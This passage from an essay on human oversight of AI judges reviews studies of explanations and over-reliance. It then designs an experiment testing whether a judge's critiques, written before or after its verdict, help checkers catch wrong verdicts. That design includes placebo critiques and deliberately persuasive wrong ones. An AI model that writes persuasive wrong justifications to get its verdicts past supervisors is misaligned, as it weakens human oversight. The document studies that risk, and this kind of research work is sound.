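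A general rating of trust in the judge can't replace any of these measures. Someone who rates her trust at 4 out of 5 may accept every right verdict and no wrong ones, or 80% of both. Ratings of helpfulness have the same weakness. In the study by Palod and colleagues, where half of the AI's answers were wrong, people judged 86.7% of the answers correct when they found the reasoning trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't. One-sided arguments for the AI's answer earned the most "helpful" ratings (83.0%) and led people to accept the most wrong answers (58.0%).

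### Revealing the answer and then the explanation

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) showed people an AI's answer before its explanation to separate the effects of the two. Twenty-seven master's students solved up to 16 RAVEN puzzles, in which the solver picks the missing panel of a visual pattern from eight options. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation, either a written rationale or a heatmap of the image regions that had most affected the AI's output. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 at every stage and could change their answer at the last two.

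| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence didn't rise until they saw the explanation, which didn't improve their accuracy. In a closer analysis of 206 attempts, accuracy changed little after the explanation. When the AI was wrong, the share of people's answers that were correct stayed at 33.67%. When the AI was right, it fell from 64.81% to 62.04%, a difference of three answers.

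The extra confidence is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that people became overconfident. A rating of 3.81 out of 5 is not a probability, so we can't compare it directly with an accuracy of 48.8%. Asking people to give their confidence as a percentage would have made that comparison possible.

The fixed order of the stages is a bigger limitation. The explanation always came last, after people had committed to an answer twice. It might have influenced them more if it had appeared with the AI's answer. Also, no group took a third look without an explanation, so part of the rise in confidence could have come from more time to think.

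Cohen and colleagues also told participants that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. That figure combined the accuracy of DCNet, the image model behind the heatmaps (87.9%), with that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote the rationales (62.5%). Participants who relied on it would have trusted DCNet too little and Claude too much.

In a second experiment, 100 students each attempted ten puzzles, with no AI or one of four kinds of AI support. People working alone were right 24.6% of the time. The four supported groups scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them. The gap in recovery described earlier, between written explanations and predicted probabilities, comes from this experiment. But the difference in recovery across the groups was not quite significant ($p = 0.055$), and Claude supplied the answers in the explanation group while DCNet supplied them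 in the probability group. The researchers also chose each group's puzzles based on which ones its AI got right and wrong.

With eight options, someone who fails to recover from the AI's wrong answer may have chosen a different wrong answer instead of accepting the AI's, so the $d'$ of 0.02 for the explanation group is a minimum.

### Logic questions on which explanations helped

The third experiment had a very different result. Eighty students, in four groups of 20, answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The AI's answers came from ChatGPT-5, and six were right and four were wrong.

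| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreement | Recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Predicted probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

With the AI right on 60% of the questions, the formula for final accuracy gives the last column from the other two:

$$0.6 \times 62.5 + 0.4 \times 27.5 = 48.5$$

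$$0.6 \times 89.2 + 0.4 \times 47.5 = 72.5$$

The other two rows are calculated the same way. Of the 24 points that AI-written explanations added, 16 came from higher agreement and 8 from higher recovery. If the explanations had only made people more willing to follow the AI, agreement would have risen and recovery would have fallen. Since both rose, the explanations seem to have helped people work out which answers were right.

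People with these explanations were more accurate than the AI, which was right 60% of the time, but that advantage depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people kept the same two rates, they would score 85% and do worse than the AI alone. The two would be equally accurate if the AI were right about 81% of the time.

The recovery figures are also less certain than the accuracy figures. Each group made 80 decisions about wrong AI answers, so the rise from 27.5% to 47.5% means 38 recoveries instead of 22. If the decisions are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the increase is about 5 to 35 percentage points. All of those decisions concerned the same four questions, and explanations of four other mistakes might have been less revealing. The paper also prints the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, probably because of a copying error,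 so it is hard to know how strong the evidence on recovery is.

Trust ratings alone would not have revealed the main result. People given AI-written explanations were 17 points more accurate than those given expert explanations and 25.5 points more accurate than those given probabilities, but the groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly. Average trust was slightly higher for probabilities than for expert explanations (4.00 against 3.80), even though people given probabilities were less accurate.

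Explanations helped with the logic questions but not with the puzzles. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because a verbal explanation suits a verbal argument, whereas a puzzle solver has to translate the words back into shapes. They also note that the models and the quality of the explanations differed. Probabilities may have helped less on the logic questions because ChatGPT-5 often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers.

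The difference in prompts may be another reason. For the puzzles, the researchers asked Claude to explain the option it thought best. For the logic questions, they asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on each of the four options. A reader who sees the case for every option may notice that the AI's preferred one has a weaker argument than another. We can't tell from the experiments which explanation is right, because all of these things changed together.

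### Ten conditions for checking facts

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had people and an AI fact-checker judge whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. On all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual people were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote of several people. Leaving those 280 to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

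The researchers then tested whether the AI could help people with the hard sentences, even though it was worse at them. They compared ten conditions, averaging 72 participants each. One group worked alone and another saw a "debate", in which the AI argued for both ratings. The other eight saw different parts of the AI's output: its search results, selected quotations, reasoning, judgments and confidence.

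Three combinations caused over-reliance:

- quotations, reasoning and judgments;
- the same three with the AI's confidence added;
- the overall judgment with the AI's confidence.

The debate, search results alone, and search results with quotations did not. In the remaining conditions, people did somewhat worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. The differences were not statistically significant, but at least one was close to the threshold, so it would be too generous to call those forms of help safe.

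| Shown to people | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Quotations, reasoning and judgments | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The study doesn't report the 45%, but it follows from the other figures in its row. The first two columns add up to about 133 for people working alone, 131 for those who saw reasoning and judgments, and 143 for those who saw only search results and quotations. So the AI's reasoning and judgments made people agree with its ratings more often without helping them tell good ratings from bad, but the quotations seemed to help. Overall accuracy was almost unchanged with search results alone, at 68.7%, and was 64.9% with the debate.

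The evidence that quotations help is weaker than the evidence that judgments harm. The p-value for quotations was 0.023, and with nine comparisons against the same baseline, there is very roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one result that strong even if no form of help works. A follow-up that combined the AI's confident ratings with majority votes from people who saw quotations reached 91.3%, but it was open to people from the earlier rounds, who had already practiced the task.

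Practice mattered a lot. In a later round, unaided people were right on 74.1% of the hard sentences, up from 67.3%. Showing people quotations no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full output with its confidence lowered their accuracy to 70.0%. Combining the AI's ratings with people's majority votes now gave 90.3% accuracy when people were unaided and 90.5% when they saw quotations. Testing critiques on newcomers may therefore be a poor way to predict how they affect a supervisor who has done the job for a year.

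### Does an explanation have to make checking cheaper?

The improvement on the logic questions is unusual. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations on 1,626 people who judged beer and book reviews or answered LSAT questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and gave no significant gain over showing only the AI's confidence. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also found that people who saw explanations agreed more often with both right and wrong answers, and that they were less likely to ask a follow-up question. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain.

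Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. If reading the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many will just accept the answer. For a supervisor, a simple version of this trade-off is that a check of $t$ minutes, at a cost of $w$ per minute, is worthwhile when

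$$t\,w < (1-a)\,H\,L$$

Here $a$ is the judge's accuracy, $H$ is the chance that a check exposes a wrong verdict, and $L$ is the loss if a wrong verdict stands. Suppose her time costs $0.50 a minute, a check exposes half of the wrong verdicts, and a wrong verdict that stands costs $80. If the judge is right 90% of the time, she should spend up to eight minutes on a check. If it is right 98% of the time, the limit is 96 seconds. A six-minute search through the record would then not be worthwhile, but the same check would be if a critique let her do it in one minute.

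Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea with mazes, which let them vary the effort directly. An AI that was right 80% of the time chose which of four exits was the real one, and its explanation was a highlighted path. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. Compared with the answer alone, the highlighted path reduced over-reliance in large mazes, which are laborious to solve, but not in small or medium ones. The researchers had expected a reduction in medium mazes too.

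They then replaced the highlighted path with written directions such as "left, up, right". The information was the same but harder to follow, and over-reliance was no lower than with no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. Over-reliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version, and each saw about three wrong answers. A bonus of 50 cents per correct maze instead of one cent also reduced over-reliance.

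These are the strongest results for the argument, because the experimenters changed how much effort checking took while the task stayed the same. But the explanations were unrealistically good. Every wrong answer came with a visible mistake, as if a judge's critique always gave the correct dates even when its verdict was wrong. A real critique may repeat the error behind the verdict or leave out the fact that would expose it.

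Fok and Weld extended the argument to 29 results from earlier studies. People and AI together beat both people alone and the AI alone in all five cases where the explanation let people verify the answer. That happened in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three, showing the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation was enough. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. A stricter test would have other people rate how easy each explanation is to check without knowing its effect.

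Later evidence is mixed. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 students judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification, a difference of four judgments out of 152. Three language models did the same task without reasoning first, and the justification raised their accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%. When the models could reason for themselves, they did just as well without the justification (85.0%). This fits the argument, since the justification helped only when the reader had not already done the work.

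The bonus result has not held up as well. Jain and colleagues offered raters a bonus equal to an hour's pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. Unaided raters did better on the sentences the AI got wrong (67.1%, up from 61.4%), but those who saw the AI's reasoning and judgments still over-relied on them. An all-or-nothing bonus may motivate people less than a payment for each right answer. Money may also make people work harder only when they can see how to check an answer, as they could with a path through a maze.

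Better assistance didn't save time either. Every form of help that Jain and colleagues tested made raters slower, and search results and quotations slowed them more than most. This doesn't refute the argument, because making a check easier can persuade people to do one they would otherwise have skipped. But it does mean that testers can't use total time to measure how hard an explanation is to check. Recording whether people open the evidence would help, since *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that few do when given links to it.

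An incoherent explanation can apparently be a useful warning even to someone who can't check the answer. The strict version of the argument, that explanations help only if they let people verify the answer, therefore seems too strong. Palod and colleagues chose participants who would mostly be unable to verify the answers. Among those who said they could not solve a problem, accuracy was 46.7% with the answer alone and 58.9% with the reasoning trace, though the groups were small.

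How easily a supervisor can check a step judge's critique depends on the verdict. Fok and Weld point out that some explanations permit only one-sided checking. A valid path proves that a maze has a way out, but an invalid path doesn't prove that it has none. A critique that calls the refund "wrong" can point to the two dates, which the supervisor can check in seconds. A critique that calls a step "correct" would have to rule out every kind of mistake, which is much harder to confirm. Critiques may therefore help her reject false alarms more than they help her find missed errors, and a single recovery rate for both would hide the difference.

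## Separating the two effects in one experiment

One experiment can measure both benefits of a critique if the tester separately varies whether the judge writes it before or after the verdict and whether the checker sees it. The critique can change the verdict only if the judge writes it first, and can change the checker's decision only if she reads it. The two choices combine into four conditions.

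The tester labels a set of steps, runs the judge on each step once in each order with private reasoning off, and saves both replies. Each checker then sees a step, the record of the run and one of the saved verdicts, with or without its critique, and decides whether the step is correct. The tester scores the judge's verdicts and the checkers' final decisions against the same step labels. Suppose these are the shares that match:

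| Order of the judge's output | Judge alone | Checker, critique hidden | Checker, critique shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict then critique | 75% | 70% | 73% |
| Critique then verdict | 80% | 74% | 80% |

The judge has only one figure for each order, because hiding a saved critique from the checker doesn't change the verdict.

### Splitting a ten-point gain

The checkers' accuracy rises by 10 points between the first condition (verdict first, critique hidden) and the last (critique first, critique shown). The gain splits into three parts:

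$$80 - 70 = \underbrace{(74-70)}_{4} + \underbrace{(73-70)}_{3} + \underbrace{(80-74-73+70)}_{3}$$

The 4 points come from better verdicts, since the checkers see no critique in either condition. The next 3 come from the checkers reading a critique that the judge wrote after the verdict, so it could not have changed the verdict. The last 3 are the interaction, because showing the critique adds 6 points when the judge wrote it before the verdict but only 3 when the judge wrote it afterward. *Relationship between mediation analysis and the structured life course approach* describes the same contrast, which epidemiologists use when two causes may reinforce each other.

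The earlier formula for final accuracy, $A = ak + (1-a)c$, shows how these figures could arise. Suppose checkers who see no critique reject one verdict in ten at random. They keep 90% of the right verdicts and correct 10% of the wrong ones, so a 5-point gain in the judge's accuracy raises the checkers' final accuracy by 4 points. Checkers correct 22% of the wrong verdicts when they see critiques written after the verdict, and 40% when they see critiques written before it.

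A study that reported only the 10-point gain would miss how the checkers compare with the judge alone. In the best condition, the checkers are right 80% of the time, which is no better than the judge alone. In the other three conditions, they make the judge's verdicts worse.

Another common analysis averages over the other factor instead of comparing single conditions. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* (Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two approaches. Averaging splits the 10 points differently, into 5.5 for writing the critique first and 4.5 for showing it. The 5.5 is not the gain from better verdicts, because half of the checkers used to calculate it could also read the critiques.

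The interaction is the hardest part to interpret. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* warns that an interaction smaller than both average effects may only reflect the scale of measurement. Here, going from 74% to 80% might take no more help than going from 70% to 73%. The warning sign is that the lines for "hidden" and "shown" neither touch nor cross on a graph of the four results.

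The formula produces a small interaction by itself. If both kinds of critique raised corrections to 22%, showing them would add 3 points with the weaker judge and 2.4 with the stronger one, because the stronger judge leaves fewer mistakes to correct. The 3-point interaction still matters to a manager who counts right decisions, but the correction rates of 22% and 40% are better evidence for the claim that critiques written first are easier to check.

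### When the two critiques differ in content

Even those two percentages can be misleading, because the two orders produce different explanations. A judge that writes its explanation first may work through the dates, while an explanation written after the verdict may just justify it. The two orders may also leave different verdicts wrong, and some mistakes are easier to spot than others.

One remedy is to compare only the steps on which both orders gave the same verdict. The step and the verdict are then identical in the two "shown" conditions, and only the critique differs. This selection is fair because the tester knows both verdicts for every step, whichever one a checker saw. But the result applies only to those steps, which are probably easier than the rest.

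A critique swap keeps the text fixed and changes the verdict. For step 5 of the refund, the tester could write, "Delivery was on 2 March, the refund was on 14 April, and the policy allows 30 days." Half of the checkers see this text under the verdict "correct" and half see it under "wrong". If their decisions follow the verdict, they are not using the dates. The text must not state a conclusion, or a mismatch between the conclusion and the verdict will reveal which verdicts the tester changed.

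The opposite swap keeps the verdict "wrong" and pairs it with the critique from each order in turn. The tester can include steps where the two orders disagreed by editing the critique to fit the verdict. But the critique is then partly the tester's work, so comparing steps where both orders gave the same verdict is cleaner.

### Placebo critiques and persuasive wrong ones

A critique may affect people just by being there. To test this, the tester adds a placebo condition, where people see a text of the same length and tone that contains nothing useful for checking. If real critiques help no more than placebos, their content isn't helping.

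*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind with 189 people learning when retirees should claim US Social Security to receive the most money. During practice, one group got no explanations, one got useful explanations and one got placebo explanations that added no information. All three groups then took a test without help. People found the placebos as satisfying as the useful explanations, but the group given useful explanations made smaller errors on the test than the placebo group ($p = 0.0025$).

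The comparison with no explanation was less clear. People given the useful explanations earned higher bonuses for accuracy ($p = 0.036$), but their average error was not significantly lower ($p = 0.073$). The study also tested what people had learned, whereas a checker can read the critique while she decides.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used explanations of other items as placebos. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, stood in for readers and estimated how far off a forecast of household electricity use was. They were right 45.0% of the time with no explanation, 47.9% with the real explanation and 45.8% with one written for another forecast. These differences were well within what chance could produce.

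Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence, regardless of its content. That may be right, but the evidence for the placebo's effect was borderline ($p = 0.051$), and the study was too small to rule out a modest effect of content.

For a step judge, a critique swapped in from another case would be a poor placebo, because a supervisor would notice that it described someone else's order. A placebo that restates the step is safer: "The agent issued a refund of $80. The payment went to the customer's card, and this step concerns that payment."

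A persuasive wrong critique tests the opposite danger. The tester marks step 5 "correct" and writes a confident, specific argument that the refund was within the policy. If checkers correct fewer wrong verdicts with this text than with a placebo, the argument is misleading them. *When AI Persuades* (2026) used the same template for valid and misleading explanations so that differences in format wouldn't affect the result. But it measured self-reported trust, so an experiment on critiques should also record whether checkers overturn the verdict.

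The tester can also damage a good critique in one way at a time. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) did this with critiques of video captions, using a language model to make separate versions that were inaccurate, incomplete or unhelpful about how to fix the problem. In the refund example, one version could state the wrong delivery date and another could leave the date out.

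Checkers who see persuasive wrong critiques should not go on to other conditions. Baer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which wrong explanations also made people worse at the task when they later worked alone.

A persuasive style can do harm even when the text isn't deliberately wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions, but reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. Response times were also longer and more variable with persuasive explanations.

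### Studies that have run part of the design

No published study appears to have run the whole design. Zhang and colleagues ran the judge's half when they compared output orders, but they did not have people check the verdicts.

Palod and colleagues came closest to running the checker's half of this experiment. They showed some people the reasoning trace that DeepSeek-R1 produced before answering, and others a justification that DeepSeek-V3 wrote afterward. The acceptance rate for right answers was 21 points higher than for wrong ones among people who saw the trace, and 16 points higher among those who saw the justification.

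The groups were so small that the 5-point difference between the two texts could easily be due to chance. The texts also came from different models, so timing was not the only difference between them. Because the answers were the same in every condition, the study could not measure any gain from better answers.

*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* also compared reviews with and without the judge's findings, but hiding the findings removed both the verdicts and the critiques. One of the two reviewers who worked without the findings had taken part in the earlier round, and one reviewer's attention faded.

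### A statistical model of the decisions

A simple comparison of percentages ignores the fact that some checkers are better than others and some steps are harder. A logistic model with random effects accounts for both. Let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if checker $i$'s final decision on step $j$ matches the step label. Let $B$ be 1 if the judge wrote the critique before the verdict, and $S$ be 1 if the checker saw it. Then

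$$\log\frac{P(y_{ij}=1)}{P(y_{ij}=0)} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 B + \beta_2 S + \beta_3 BS + u_i + v_j$$

$$u_i \sim N(0,\sigma_u^2), \qquad v_j \sim N(0,\sigma_v^2)$$

$u_i$ is higher for better checkers, and $v_j$ is higher for easier steps. The coefficients $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ correspond to the three parts of the gain, measured in log-odds. If checkers and steps didn't vary, the invented results would give $\beta_1 = 0.20$, $\beta_2 = 0.15$ and $\beta_3 = 0.19$. To report percentage points, the tester uses the fitted model to predict accuracy in each condition, averages over checkers and steps, and subtracts.

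Coding the conditions as 0 and 1 makes $\beta_1$ the effect of writing first when the critique is hidden, which is the effect of interest here. Coding them as −0.5 and 0.5 would make $\beta_1$ the average effect of writing first across hidden and shown critiques.

Critiques may help on some steps and mislead on others. The model should therefore let the effect of $S$ vary by step, if there are enough steps to estimate this. If the model assumes the same effect at every step, a result that depends on a few unusually clear critiques could look more general than it is.

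Lukassen and colleagues used a similar model with a random effect for items. They had only two language models as readers, so they gave each a fixed effect. A study with many checkers needs the random effect $u_i$, because its conclusions should extend to people who did not take part.

The tester should fit a second model that predicts whether the checker rejects the verdict and includes a term for whether the verdict is wrong. If critiques raise the log-odds of rejection more for wrong verdicts than for right ones, they have helped the checker tell the two apart and not just changed its threshold for rejecting.

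### How many decisions the experiment needs

Suppose that checkers correct 40% of wrong verdicts without critiques, and the tester wants to detect a rise to 55%. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for comparing two proportions. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs

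$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,0.40 \times 0.60 + 0.55 \times 0.45\,]}{(0.55 - 0.40)^2} \approx 170$$

This assumes 170 independent decisions. If each checker works in one condition and makes $m$ of them, and decisions by the same person have a correlation of $\rho$, the tester multiplies the number by the design effect:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 9 \times 0.1 = 1.9$$

With ten decisions per checker and a correlation of 0.1, each condition needs about 320 decisions, or about 32 checkers. The four conditions together need about 130. The number depends heavily on the size of the effect:

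| Wrong verdicts corrected | Independent decisions per condition | Decisions with ten per checker | Checkers per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 45% | 1,530 | 2,900 | 290 |
| 40% to 50% | 385 | 730 | 73 |
| 40% to 55% | 170 | 320 | 32 |
| 40% to 60% | 95 | 180 | 18 |

These are decisions about wrong verdicts only. If one verdict in four is wrong, a checker has to review 40 verdicts to make ten such decisions, which may take her an hour or more.

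A 15-point rise may also be optimistic. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* reports an 18-point gain in planted flaws found, but its standard errors imply a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 32 points. Naqvi and colleagues advise treating published effects as upper bounds and planning from the low end of the interval, which is closer to the first row of the table.

Estimating the interaction takes far more data than estimating an average effect. The standard error of an interaction is twice that of an average effect. If the interaction is also half as large as the average effect, its ratio of effect to error is a quarter as large, and making up the difference takes $4^2 = 16$ times the data (Andrew Gelman, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, 2023).

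An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect would have only a 10% chance of detecting such an interaction. If the interaction did turn out statistically significant, the estimate would on average be more than three times the true size.

Measuring changes in overall accuracy takes many decisions even without an interaction. In the invented results, detecting the three parts of 4, 3 and 3 points would take about 2,000, 3,600 and 6,600 independent decisions per condition. Most of those decisions would concern right verdicts, where critiques had no effect in that example. The 3-point gain from showing a critique came from a rise in the share of errors that people corrected, from 10% to 22%, and about 140 decisions on wrong verdicts would be enough to detect that rise. The tester still has to check how many right verdicts people reject.

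The tester can reduce the checkers' work in two other ways. The judge's own gain can be measured on thousands of labeled steps without any checkers. Where both orders give the same verdict, the checker sees the same screen in the two "hidden" conditions, so one set of decisions can be used for both. If the two orders differed on 80 of 500 steps, the other 420 would need only one set.

More checkers can't make up for too few steps. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018) point out in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* that most power formulas don't cover experiments that sample both people and materials. They recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments, for example 40 people and 40 items. That number doesn't apply directly to decisions about verdicts, but the reason for wanting many items does. A tester can simulate data from the logistic model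 with different numbers of checkers and steps, and count how often the analysis detects the effect.

The calculation also assumes that each checker works in only one condition. Rotating everyone through all four would require fewer people, because each checker can be compared with herself across conditions. But a checker who has read 20 critiques may have learned what the judge tends to miss, and could use that knowledge in the conditions without critiques.

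### Choosing checkers and wrong verdicts

The checkers should resemble the people who will do the checking in practice. Palod and colleagues recruited high-school graduates, which suited a study of people who have to rely on the explanation. A supervisor can look up the delivery date, so an experiment about supervisors should recruit people who know the returns policy and give them the full record.

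Palod and colleagues also gave everyone the same four problems, plus four more drawn at random for each person. The shared problems make the groups easier to compare, and the random ones keep the result from depending on a small set of problems.

A realistic error rate may leave too few mistakes to study. If the judge is wrong 5% of the time, a checker would have to review 200 verdicts to see ten errors. For this reason, Palod and colleagues made half of the answers wrong, but such frequent errors may make people more suspicious than they would be at work. An error rate of about one in four is a reasonable compromise, ideally with a smaller group that sees errors at the true rate. The tester should tell both groups the same thing about the judge's reliability.

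*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* used questions selected so that the AI was right on exactly 60% in every condition. That was sensible for comparing explanations, but doing the same in the four-condition experiment would remove the gain from better verdicts, which the experiment needs to measure.

Instead, the tester can include every step on which at least one order was wrong, add a random tenth of the steps on which both were right, and count each of these sampled steps ten times in the analysis. This gives checkers more errors to find while preserving the difference between the orders.

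### What to fix in advance

The judge must stay the same throughout. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends recording the model version, full prompts, scoring rules, settings and tools, along with how much of the earlier record the judge saw. It also recommends deciding in advance how to handle unusable replies and uncertain labels.

How the software handles unreadable verdicts can affect the result. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of AI judges debate which of two answers was better. Accuracy rose by up to 32 points after the debate. But when the software couldn't read a judge's first verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A, and it didn't log how often this happened. Yang and colleagues therefore don't attribute the gain to the debate.

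A test of output order could go wrong in the same way. If a long critique uses up the word limit before the judge gives a verdict, and the software records the missing verdict as "correct", writing the critique first will seem to make the judge more lenient. The tester should save the raw replies, report how many had no readable verdict in each order, and score those replies by the same rule in both orders.

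The plan should also specify the main comparison. Kahan and colleagues report that many medical trials set up to test an interaction are too small to detect one. For most teams, the best main comparison is the share of wrong verdicts that checkers correct with and without a critique, using verdicts the judge gave before writing any critique. The plan should also limit how much more often checkers may reject right verdicts, so that a critique doesn't count as successful just because it makes them more suspicious.

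### Piloting with a model instead of people

A language model can play the checker in a low-cost pilot to test whether a placebo gives away the answer, whether a planted error is impossible to find and whether the analysis runs. Such a pilot is much less reliable for predicting how critiques will affect people. In the earlier study of competition mathematics by Zhu and colleagues, justifications raised accuracy by about 30 points for models that could not reason first, but slightly lowered it for the students.

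In another experiment, Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the inputs to the electricity forecasts and asked the two models which forecasts were unreliable. The models caught 30% of the bad forecasts without an explanation and 15% with one. A pilot with models like this one gives good reason to test whether critiques hide unusual errors from people too, but it can't show how large the effect on people would be. Lukassen and colleagues think it could be larger than the effect on models.

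Before relying on a model for more than this, the tester should test a small group of people on the same materials. The model needs to reproduce the difference between conditions found in people, since it could match their average accuracy and still react to critiques in the opposite way. Even a model that passes can't replace people in measuring checking time or fatigue.
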